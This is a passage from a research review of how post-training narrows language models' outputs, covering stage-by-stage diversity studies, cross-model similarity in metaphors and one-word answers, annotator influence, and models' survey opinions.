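The team also tried to get narrow answers from base models without training them further. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" to complete, it produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. They then added a cheerful opening, "Sure! Happy to help." With it, 87% of Llama's completions compared time to a river, while 85% of those from the Olmo 3 base model and 76% of those from the Qwen3 base model compared it to a thief.

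Other prompts had the opposite effect. In one test, the prompt began with three example metaphors. When these were clichés, such as comparing life to a rollercoaster, 82% of the completions used a river and 17% a thief. When the examples were less conventional, the river's share fell to 27% and the thief's to 2%, and the rest were spread over 26 other images.

How varied a base model's outputs are depends on the prompt, because the model predicts what would plausibly come next. After a list of clichés or a helpful greeting, another cliché is plausible. Post-training may narrow outputs partly by permanently putting the model in the role of an assistant, where the base model would already have written predictably. This is consistent with Fortier and colleagues needing only a small number of examples to make a model strongly favour certain outputs.

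It is less clear where the base models learned that assistants are predictable. They may have learned it from people's writing or from the many chatbot answers in recent web text. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 converged with less prompting than the others because its pretraining data contained more text in the style of instructions and answers. If so, some of what looks like a base model's own preference may come from earlier assistants and, through them, from their annotators.

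Pretraining also does not fully determine which image of time a model uses. The base model of Olmo 3 favoured comparing time to a thief under the assistant-style prompt, yet the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from its post-trained versions all compare time to a river. They suggest that a base model contains several strong associations, and that the training data or the prompt brings out one of them. A slight preference among annotators could help determine which one, even if the annotators did not create the associations.

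### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how variety is measured. Liu tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, another assistant built on Mistral-7B, with several measures. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 1% of 200 questions when they were grouped by shared pairs of characters. When they were grouped by sentence embeddings, this happened on 78% of the first 50 questions with one embedding model and 92% with another. There was almost no agreement between the two embedding models on which questions had fewer clusters. Liu treats the similar totals as confirmation of collapse, but the low agreement on individual questions is a reason to distrust any one count.

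Measures of variety in wording and in meaning can move in opposite directions, as they did for Olmo 3, and both can miss what a reader would notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) examines how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall. Both became less varied even with a training method designed to preserve variety.

The prompts also affect the result. Liu and Fortier et al. both tested the same small Tülu model after SFT and again after preference tuning and RLVR. Liu found slightly more variety after the later stages, while Fortier et al. found much less. Their different measures do not fully explain this, because Fortier et al. also counted repeated word sequences and found that repetition increased. Liu asked factual questions, where an assistant may word the same answer in many ways. Fortier et al. asked for things like songs for a rainy night, where many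 different answers are acceptable.

Answer length also affects measured variety. When Liu limited Qwen3-14B's answers to 40 tokens, all ten answers fell into one cluster for 32% of 50 questions. With a 200-token limit, this happened for 8% of questions. Longer answers leave more room for the wording to differ, so a training stage that makes a model write more can appear to increase variety.

The studies also measure from different starting points. Kirk and colleagues could measure only what RLHF removed after SFT, and Fortier and colleagues only what DPO and RLVR removed after SFT. Both Karouzos and colleagues and Liu could compare against base models, but a base model's variety includes rambling, errors and answers to questions the user didn't ask. SFT removes most of these, so measuring the loss from the base model makes SFT look worse.

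### Whether supervised fine-tuning is to blame

Several results point to SFT, the stage where Think lost most of its variety. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that OLMo 2 and Zephyr's stories became more predictable mainly during SFT. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used no preference labels and found that as SFT raised models' chances of solving a problem at the first attempt, their chances of solving it in at least one of many attempts fell rapidly. The models had concentrated on a single line of reasoning and a single answer, and reinforcement learning did not reverse that fall.

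Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate examples, so the variety of its outputs should depend on the variety of those examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tests this idea by comparing the chance that two of a model's outputs match with the chance that two samples from the target population match. A model has collapsed if its outputs match more often than the population's samples do, and it is too varied if they match less often. More fine-tuning data from the target population brought the two chances closer together, which suggests that imitation itself does not cause collapse.

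The source of the fine-tuning examples also affects variety. In *Learning by Surprise* (2024), Llama 2 produced less and less varied text as researchers repeatedly fine-tuned it on AI-written documents, but not when they used only documents written by people. The effect was milder in Olmo 3, where Instruct regained variety during SFT when its examples came from more sources.

Most of the SFT examples in the stage-by-stage studies came from other assistants, so a model can lose variety during SFT because of preference tuning done earlier on another model. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human preferences before their answers were used as SFT examples for Olmo 3 Instruct. ChatGPT generated the conversations used for Zephyr's SFT. If preference tuning had narrowed ChatGPT's answers, Zephyr would have learned the narrower range during SFT, and a comparison of Zephyr's stages would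 attribute the loss to SFT rather than to ChatGPT's preference tuning.

This does not make annotators responsible for all of the variety lost at SFT. Two models will have less varied habits than thousands of human writers, even if neither was tuned on preferences. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 also learned much of their reasoning from rewards for correct answers. Fortier and colleagues produced strong favourites in a base model by fine-tuning it on a small dataset, most of which did not come from assistants. But Claude wrote the metaphors in that dataset, and they used Tülu 3's reward model to choose which version of the fine-tuned model to test.

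A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a base model on answers to the same prompts. One copy would train on answers written by many people, and the other on answers of similar length and format from a preference-tuned assistant. If only the second copy's outputs became less varied, the assistant's training would be the likely cause. Kirk and colleagues could have run half of this test, since people had written the summaries they used for SFT, but they did not compare the fine-tuned model with the base model.

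### Who supplied the preference labels

The studies also differ in whose preferences they used.

| Study and model | Source of preference labels | Source of SFT examples |
|---|---|---|
| Padmakumar and He, InstructGPT | OpenAI's contractors | People |
| Kirk and colleagues, summaries | Annotators hired for OpenAI's summarisation project | Reddit users |
| Kirk and colleagues, instructions | Human annotators | Text-davinci-003 |
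| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Think | Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model | Two AI models |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Instruct | The same method, plus GPT judges | Several AI models |
| Liu, Zephyr | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
| Liu and Fortier and colleagues, Tülu 3 | Mainly GPT-4o | People and AI models |

The developers of Olmo 3 Think built its preference pairs with Delta Learning, which takes one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. It treats the stronger model's response as the winner, so nobody judged the pairs individually. Fortier and colleagues also used Olmo 3, so their results for it depend on the same kinds of pairs.

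All three of the 2026 studies therefore measured preference tuning with labels that came mostly from AI systems or from assumptions about which model was better. Labels from a crowd of annotators might have narrowed outputs more or less than these did. *Diverging Preferences* found that an AI judge often picks a clear winner on pairs of responses that divide people, and such consistent labels could narrow outputs more than a crowd's would. But a crowd may share tastes that an AI judge lacks, and those tastes could also narrow outputs.

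The best evidence on human labels is still the summarisation experiment by Kirk and colleagues, in which RLHF on annotators' comparisons reduced output variety. The experiment covered only one task and used models that are now several years old. It also does not separate the effect of the annotators' tastes from the effect of optimising a score, since optimising for labels from any source might have reduced variety too.

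No published experiment appears to have measured how changing only the number or mix of human annotators affects the variety of a trained model's outputs. Researchers have nevertheless called for broader groups of annotators. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), for example, recommends choosing annotators who reflect the diversity of the population that a model will serve. Fairness may justify this, but a model trained on a broad group's pooled labels could still give everyone the same answer.

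Existing data could be used to test whether the number of annotators affects output variety. According to *MixDPO* (2026), about 115 people labeled Anthropic's early dataset, while 3,196 contributed to Community Alignment. Comparing models trained on these two datasets would not be a fair test, because the prompts, responses and languages also differ. A fairer test would use two samples from Community Alignment, whose annotators made about 60 comparisons each. One sample could contain every comparison by 100 people and the other two comparisons by each of 3,000 people, giving each sample about 6,000 labels. If the samples had similar prompts and the models had the same starting point, any consistent difference in output variety would be due to the number of annotators. If both models narrowed equally, the quirks of small crowds would be an unlikely cause, leaving shared tastes, optimisation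 and the earlier stages of training as possible causes.

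## Whether the lost variety was worth keeping

Some of a base model's variety is rambling and mistakes, and users lose nothing when training removes them. We should ask how much of the lost variety was good before blaming annotators, reward models or fine-tuning.

### Counting only outputs that work

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, count distinct outputs only if they pass a quality test. Their main experiment uses programs because a computer can check them. They took 108 programming-contest problems and removed everything but the description of the input. A model could then write any function that accepted that input. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results on every input. Each model wrote 32 programs per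 problem, and its score was the number of distinct valid programs divided by the number it wrote.

Suppose a base model and a tuned model write ten programs each. Only four of the base model's programs run, but all four do different things, so it scores 0.4. Nine of the tuned model's programs run, and they do six different things, so it scores 0.6. The tuned model scores higher even though a third of its working programs are repeats and none of the base model's are.

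The real results followed this pattern. Preference-tuned models scored higher on average than base and SFT models, although DPO alone beat SFT by a margin small enough to be chance. Among valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models did. They still scored higher overall because many more of their programs ran.

The ranking could change with more attempts. If the tuned model in the example can write only six different programs, it would still produce just six in 100 attempts and score 0.06. The base model would produce about 40 working programs and score 0.2 even if half were repeats. Shypula and colleagues leave open whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner than others.

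For stories, they had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs. A pair's score is the product of the two quality ratings and the difference between the stories. They report that preference-tuned models also score higher than SFT models on stories, but the individual scores in their appendix do not support this. The table averages those scores for Tülu 3 over two model sizes and three prompt styles, on a scale from 0 to 100.

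| Tülu 3 | Quality | Difference between stories | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41 | 69 | 12.3 |
| After SFT | 60 | 57 | 19.4 |
| After DPO | 89 | 29 | 18.9 |
| After RLVR | 90 | 27 | 18.5 |

DPO raised quality by about half and cut the difference between stories by about half, which left the combined score almost unchanged. The formula gives quality a lot of weight because it multiplies by both stories' ratings. If quality counted only once, the SFT model would score 34, the base model 28 and the DPO model 26, by a rough calculation from these averages. Whether preference tuning was worthwhile for stories therefore depends on how much variety one would give up for a better story, which measurement can't settle.

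Tülu 3's preference labels came mainly from GPT-4o, but Meta tuned Llama 2 Chat on comparisons made by its annotators. Llama 2 Chat had a lower combined score than its base model in four of six tests. The judge gave the chat model's stories low marks for quality, though, so the lower scores are weak evidence about variety.

### How much of the loss was errors

Karouzos and colleagues separated the variety Olmo 3 lost through removing errors from the variety it lost among correct answers. On six tasks where a program can check the answers, they measured the variety of all 16 answers to a prompt, then of the correct ones alone. For example, if variety fell during training by 0.2 across all answers and by 0.1 among correct ones, half of the loss would have come from removing errors.

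| Task | Share of the loss that persisted among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.4% |
| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

IFEval checks whether an answer follows formatting constraints. Correct answers can therefore differ in almost everything they say, so a model can lose a lot of good variety on this benchmark. On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety was in programs that did not work.

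Stories have no correct answers, so this method cannot divide the loss. The finished Think and Instruct models won more than 97% of story comparisons with the base model, although their effective number of different stories was 63% lower. The AI judge read one story from each model at a time, so a model that wrote the same excellent story 16 times would win every comparison.

Annotators who compare two responses at a time don't see how much a model's responses vary across many requests. A parent who wants one bedtime story is better off with the tuned model, but a teacher whose 30 pupils each ask for a story may not be, because the stories may be too similar.

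### Several views in one answer

Variety between answers can also fall because each answer contains more. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Llama 2 Chat. They collected five answers per question from each model, using 434 questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended ones, such as who is the greatest woman in history. On the disputed questions, the Chat model's answers were about eleven times as long as the base model's and shared more words with one another. GPT-4 rated the Chat model's answers 4.78 out of 5 for helpfulness and the base model's 2.21.

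Most of the base model's answers to disputed questions took one side, while the Chat model consistently tended to present both. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, in which different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which a single answer covers the range of reasonable views.

They then looked for useful information that training had suppressed. For the 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 judged whether a Chat answer covered everything in a base answer. When the base answer contained something new, GPT-4 usually judged it unhelpful. This is good evidence that much of the lost text was worthless, but GPT-4 is itself a preference-tuned assistant and may undervalue the same things that the Chat model leaves out.

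Another of their results suggests that some of the loss was avoidable. They put three worked examples in the base model's prompt instead of training it. On the disputed questions, prompting achieved about 70% of the Chat model's gain in helpfulness with about a third of the increase in shared words. But the prompted answers were half as long as the Chat model's, which may account for some of the difference in shared words.

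One answer that lists three views differs from three answers that each express one. Suppose that 60% of a town's residents want to ban cars from the centre, 30% want to charge drivers and 10% want no change. One model describes all three positions to everyone who asks. Another argues for only one position in each answer, and each position appears in proportion to its support among residents. Someone trying to decide learns more from the first model, because each of the second model's users sees only one case, and for six in ten of them it is the majority's.

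But the list doesn't show how common each view is unless the model adds figures. Every user also gets the same list, so a fourth position the model omits is missing for everyone. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an overall coverage score can hide such an omission when few people hold the missing view. Lake and colleagues could not detect this with their labels, because an answer counted as "both" whatever arguments it gave for each side.

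Listing both sides can also be the wrong response. One of the disputed questions was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and a plain no is a better answer than an even-handed one. A list of metaphors helps a writer who is choosing one, but a single poem that compares time to a river, a thief and a debt cannot replace three poems, each built on one of those comparisons.

### Too uniform or too varied

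A base model's variety is a poor standard for how varied a tuned model should be if some of that variety is error. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses people as the standard. It divides the probability that two of a model's answers match by the probability that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. For example, if 60% of people favour a policy and 40% oppose it, two people chosen at random give the same answer 52% of the time. If a model always answers "favour", its answers always match, so its ratio is 1 divided by 0.52, or about 1.92.

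The researchers had four small models answer three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the models gave answers that were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, gave answers about as varied as people's.

For programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of the models' programs with that of people's accepted solutions. Two models were too varied, Qwen3.5-2B with a ratio of 0.74 and Qwen3.5-4B with a ratio of 0.84. This may partly be another case of errors counting as variety. Only 43% of Qwen3.5-2B's programs and 13.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's were readable as Python, and the comparison included every readable program, whether or not it solved the problem.

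Supervised fine-tuning on human answers corrected both faults. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. Fine-tuning on the full set of human programs brought the two low ratios up to 0.92 and 1.00. Small amounts of data sometimes moved the ratio further from 1. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio started at 0.99 and rose as high as 2.22 before falling back.

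A ratio of 1 does not mean that a model's answers match people's. If 60% of people favoured a policy and the model favoured it 40% of the time, the ratio would be 1, but the model would have the majority view wrong. The researchers also measured how much of a model's probability would have to move to match people's answers. The median was between 32% and 76% before fine-tuning and fell to between 6% and 11% after fine-tuning on all the data.

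This remedy gives the model a specific population to match, unlike the changes to preference tuning that restore variety by altering the reward or the penalty. Matching a population makes sense for a survey but not for questions of fact.

### What different tasks need

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types by which differences a user would find meaningful. Answers to a factual question with one correct answer should not vary. When the researchers raised the temperature or asked for different responses, models gave about two different answers per question, so at least one had to be wrong. Instructions suited to the type of question kept GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to a single answer.

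For mathematics problems, instructions of this kind produced two or three solution methods. Narrower outputs are better when they leave out wrong answers, but can be a disadvantage on hard problems when they leave out methods.

Where many answers are good, more of the lost variety was probably worth keeping. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared five tuned models with people on three tasks: thinking of uses for everyday objects, listing unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. A human response counted as "reached" if at least one of a model's responses had a similar meaning, as measured by embeddings. At a temperature of 1, the models reached on average 50% to 55% of the human responses on each task, while an equally large sample of other people reached about 89%.

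The models fell furthest behind on unusual human responses. In a closer look at one model's fan fiction, the human passages it missed were more likely to include characters from outside the Harry Potter universe and fragmentary prose. Some of the human writing was presumably poor. Yang and colleagues also did not test base models, so the gap cannot be attributed to preference tuning. Still, the models left out much of what people write, and this result does not depend on counting a base model's errors as variety.

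Restoring variety in such tasks need not make the answers worse. Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4o to vary elements such as tone, genre and point of view in creative writing, and to vary its responses to other kinds of request in ways that suited the task. Its responses became more varied, and AI judges using a checklist for each prompt found no significant drop in quality. When the researchers measured variety by vocabulary and quality by a reward model's scores, more variety came with much lower quality. Because they changed both measures at once, this does not prove that the reward model penalised good variety. The trade-off was also more noticeable in the smaller open models they tested.

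A quality threshold cannot settle how much variety to keep when people's values differ, because they would set the threshold in different places. Someone asking for advice may be best served by a fair account of several positions, while a researcher simulating public opinion needs answers in the same proportions as the public's views. If a threshold based on a pooled reward model excludes a minority's favourite answer, the quality-adjusted score will not fall when that answer disappears.

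## Similarity between models, and whose views they express

A user who keeps getting the same metaphor from one chatbot can try another company's, but the two models often don't differ much. Annotators may be one reason, because companies have trained most of these models on people's ratings. Annotators may also be a source of the political and moral opinions that models express.

### Repetition within and between models

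To see how alike models are on real requests, Jiang and colleagues started with 37,426 short English queries from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o classified 26,070 of them as open-ended, meaning that many different answers would be acceptable. Of these, 58% asked for creative writing and 15% for brainstorming.

The researchers then put 100 of the open-ended queries to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of them. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same query had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in China and the United States, averaged 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both models used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold,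 eye-catching".

Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 25 models' 1,250 answers to each query and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. For comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues point out that all 50 would come from one model if every model had its own kind of answer, and that about 22 of the 25 models would appear if they were interchangeable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models overlapped but were still distinguishable.

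In the best-known result, Jiang and colleagues plotted models' metaphors for time and described two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues later labelled the metaphors from 43 of the original models and found that 90.2% involved a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. This was one dominant image with many rare ones, rather than two groups. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. In their October 2026 revision, Jiang and colleagues describe the groups more cautiously, as two visible regions of the plot.

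Two answers to the same question score fairly high even when their ideas differ, and 20% to 32% of such pairs also passed 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Nobody knows how often pairs of human answers would pass it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and left them out.

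Jiang and colleagues also collected an unusually large number of human judgements for each item. For 50 of the queries, 25 people rated each of 15 answers and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs, for a total of 31,250 judgements. The researchers compared these with scores from six leading reward models and four AI judges. The automatic scores tracked people's average ratings less well when the raters disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, which would lead training to favour one of them for no good reason.

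Part of this drop would occur even with a good reward model. Answers that divide people tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale, and when averages are that close together, small errors are enough to change their order. The result fits the finding in *Diverging Preferences* that reward models don't identify disputed pairs, but it does not show that they favour the most common answer.

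### One-word answers

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than 20 developers for single words and counted exact matches, which avoided the need for similarity scores. Each model received 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees, hammer 95% of the tools and rose 92% of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When the models were asked just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

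Models that avoided the most common answer mostly agreed on the second choice. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. Asking for something unusual added little variety. In an earlier round with 44 models, requests for an unusual fruit produced durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%.

Parikh compared the models with American students whom psychologists had asked to list members of many categories, using the first item each student gave. Models were more concentrated than the students in 18 of 20 categories, and the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of students listed oak as their first tree. Counting one vote per model instead of eight answers made little difference. In the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The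 gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the students answered around 2004 and were listing as many items as they could.

### Similar meanings in different forms

Models may also be growing more alike over time. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, pairing only models from different companies. The average embedding distance between two models' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when they were asked for unusual uses for everyday objects. On the 100 queries from Jiang and colleagues, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

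Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found that whether model families are becoming more alike depends on the measure. They applied 25 measures to five families of open models, with one release from each year between 2024 and 2026. The distance between families fell by 10.0% when measured with embeddings, but rose by 9.6% when measured by matching answers sentence by sentence. The sentence measure is probably the better guide to meaning. When people rated how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning, their ratings correlated at 0.61 with the sentence measure and 0.42 with the embedding measure. Individual models became more repetitive. Of the 22 measures of variety within a model that changed significantly, 17 fell.

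Qiu and colleagues then compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 at each stage of training. The embedding distance between the two models' answers was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. The models also became more alike on the sentence measure and on two measures of shared wording. But they came to differ more in their use of headings and in their stock openings and closings, and less in how many lists they used. The gap in vocabulary richness grew during DPO and then shrank.

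The answers therefore became more alike in meaning during preference tuning, although neither model's preference labels came mainly from annotators. But the Allen Institute for AI built both models, so their training data may overlap in other ways, and two models are a small sample.

### Why companies' models might agree

Shared annotators, shared pretraining text and training on one another's outputs would all make companies' models similar. More precise measurements of the similarity cannot distinguish between these causes.

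Some companies used labels from the same people. Meta, for example, reused Anthropic's. OpenAI's and Anthropic's labelling guidelines also had similar aims. But Jiang, Patel, Parikh and their colleagues did not know who had labelled the data for each commercial model, so they could not test whether models whose data came from the same labelling firm were more alike.

Models could also agree without any annotators in common if most people share a mild preference. Suppose that two companies hire entirely different people, and that 60% of each group prefer a river metaphor to one about a thief. One person from each group would make the same choice 52% of the time. If both models start out choosing each metaphor half the time and are trained with β at 0.1, each will choose the river 98.3% of the time, and they will agree 97% of the time. The quirks of a small crowd, however, should make companies'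 models differ unless the companies hire the same crowd.

Parikh's results allow a crude comparison of Chinese and American models. He measured, in bits, how surprising each model's answers were given the other models' answers. Each extra bit means that the answers were on average half as likely. Models from Chinese developers averaged 1.59 bits and those from the leading American ones 1.54, so both groups' answers were about equally close to the common ones. Chinese companies probably hire mostly different annotators, which would count against shared annotators as the main cause of the similarity. But they may also have trained on text from American models.

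There is better evidence for shared pretraining as a cause. Parikh took the most common answers in each category, usually about six, and checked which one several base models gave the highest probability. The base models ranked the most common answer overall first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and SFT did not increase that share. Fortier and colleagues gave three base models assistant-style prompts and also found some agreement on subjects other than time. The table shows each model's most common image.

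| Subject | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

All three models used the same images for doubt and language and closely related images for hope, but their images for nostalgia had little in common. Pretraining seems to give models some shared preferences without determining every choice.

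The models' top answer matched the one most common in ordinary text in only 14 of Parikh's 96 categories. For example, "potato" is more common than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers.

Recent base models may also have learned from chatbot text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that this can't be ruled out for models such as Llama and Mistral, and treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, as relatively free of chatbot text. Repeating Parikh's ranking test on such a model would show whether the preference for oak and carrot existed before chatbot text spread across the web.

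Developers also deliberately train models on other models' outputs, most visibly in SFT. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) recovered large amounts of post-training data from finished open models, which readily repeated it. The paper points out that a company training on another model's answers is therefore indirectly training on that model's original data. Annotators' influence could spread between models in the same way.

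Parikh's test of the largest Olmo model suggests how a habit might spread in this way. The table shows how often its answers matched the 105 models' most common answers, and how often it answered "serendipity" when asked to pick a word.

| Olmo 3.1 32B | Matches the overall favourite | "Serendipity" |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 23% | 0% |
| After SFT | 54% | 14% |
| After DPO | 58% | 7% |
| After RLVR | 57% | 2% |

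Only 395 of about 2.15 million SFT examples contain the word "serendipity". In examples that involve an invented random-word tool, the tool returns it most often. This is only a correlation, and two smaller models did not produce the word at any stage. Part of the jump in the first column also comes from the base model learning to answer questions at all. Even so, preference tuning made this model less likely to say "serendipity", so its preference data cannot have caused the habit.

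Post-training can also move a model away from the others, so models that share pretraining text can differ in how conventional they are. DeepSeek built v3-0324 and v3.2 on the same pretraining run, although v3.2 went through further training. v3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and v3.2 scored 3.23, so v3.2's answers were on average about a third as likely as v3-0324's.

### Opinions in survey answers

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA to compare models' opinions with those of the public. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. According to *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, and the dataset records the answers of 60 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party.

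Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99%. Later studies have found political leanings in newer models too. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, lists several in which major assistants gave left-libertarian answers to political questionnaires.

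*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports a similar test in which a newer model, GPT-4.1, leaned slightly toward Democrats. On the scale used, 1 means that the model's answers are distributed exactly as a group's are. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans, so the gap between the parties was much smaller than the model's distance from either. These scores are averages over about 1,500 questions, so they cannot be compared directly with the Biden figure, which measures a single opinion.

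Models' answers differ from people's partly in how widely they are spread across the options. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, measured an average distance of 0.22 between a one-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to OpinionQA and the public's. Fine-tuning on people's answers reduced the distance to 0.13 on new questions. Adjusting the temperature, which cannot change the order in which a model ranks the options, reduced it to 0.17, more than half of that improvement.

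A narrow range of outputs can also hide differences between people. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) used models to simulate populations of individuals, and compared how much each individual's answers varied with how much the whole population's did. This distinguishes a population whose members differ from each other from one whose members all vary in the same way. No model matched human diversity on this measure, and models trained with RLHF or AI feedback were generally less diverse than versions with only instruction fine-tuning. This suggests that preference tuning reduces diversity, but the comparison combines human and AI feedback, so it can't isolate the effect of human annotators.

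### Default answers and requests for another view

A model that favours one view may still be able to express others when asked. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes a model's default answer from its steerability, or how well it adopts a view the user specifies. A chatbot that suggests meat recipes by default does little harm if it switches to vegan ones as soon as a user says they are vegan.

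The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposing values. They trained models to favour one side of a value, then tested them on new questions, including some about work and family, two subjects left out of training. With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions. They also became worse at choosing the other side when the researchers explicitly asked for it. RLHF and DPO produced the same two effects, which grew stronger with more training or a weaker KL penalty.

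Steering might have failed because the models were refusing to give the other answer, or because they could no longer tell which answer it was. To find out, the researchers described a value and asked the models which of the two answers expressed it. The models also got this wrong on most of the questions where steering failed. The researchers then gave the most affected Llama models a little extra training on recognising both sides. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained defaults. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may account for some of the recovery.

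Dierking and colleagues designed the training to be one-sided and don't claim that it resembles a commercial model's. No annotators supplied the preferences. The experiment shows that consistent labels on one value can change answers on subjects the labels didn't cover, and that the damage affects more than the model's default answers. The quick recovery suggests that a company could keep a default view and still serve people who want a different one.

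They also propose choosing the range of default views directly. A developer sets a target share for each view, and training maximises reward while penalising departures from the target. At the optimum, each view's share is proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

Here α runs from 0, where the target has no effect, to 1, where the model's answers match it. If ordinary RLHF turns a 60–40 split into 98.3% for the majority view and the developer sets the target at 60–40, that view gets about 90% of answers when α is 0.5 and 68% when α is 0.9. In two preliminary tests on a small Llama model, a practical version of the method moved the views closer to their target while still raising the reward on a different value.

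### Whether the views are the annotators' own

There is good evidence that many models express a narrower range of views than people do, but those views are not necessarily the annotators'. Santurkar and colleagues say that internet users, crowdworkers and model designers all shape a model's opinions.

Even if a view did come from annotators, its share of the model's answers would be a poor guide to how many of them held it. Under the idealised formula for RLHF, with β at 0.1 and a starting model that is evenly divided, a 61% majority among annotators is enough to produce a 99% approval rating in the model's answers.

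The direction of a model's lean is not reliable evidence of its annotators' views either. Annotators may reward a view because their instructions favour it, or because the answer that expresses it is clearer. Training on one subject can also shift a model's opinions on others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, models fine-tuned on left-leaning material about economics or music also changed their answers about gun policy and sexual harassment. A model could therefore develop a lean on gun policy even if no annotator had ever judged an answer about guns.

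Some of the opinions are also hard to explain from what is known about the annotators. Few of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey were American, and their views of an American president cannot be inferred from their nationality and age. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 simulated American Democrats and liberals more accurately than Republicans and conservatives. On questions about capitalism in China, the model was poor at simulating Chinese people with low incomes or without a college degree. DeepSeek's annotators are unlikely to have been American liberals. The model may have picked up these views from English text or from other chatbots, and annotators' education may also have contributed.

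Researchers could test directly whether a model picks up its annotators' opinions. They could recruit two groups of annotators who disagree on a set of survey questions, have both judge the same responses under the same instructions, and train two copies of the same model, one on each group's labels. They could then ask both copies the survey questions. If the copies differed in the same direction as the groups, the annotators' views would have reached the model. If both copies gave the same answers, those answers would more likely have come from the starting model, the instructions or tastes that the two groups shared.
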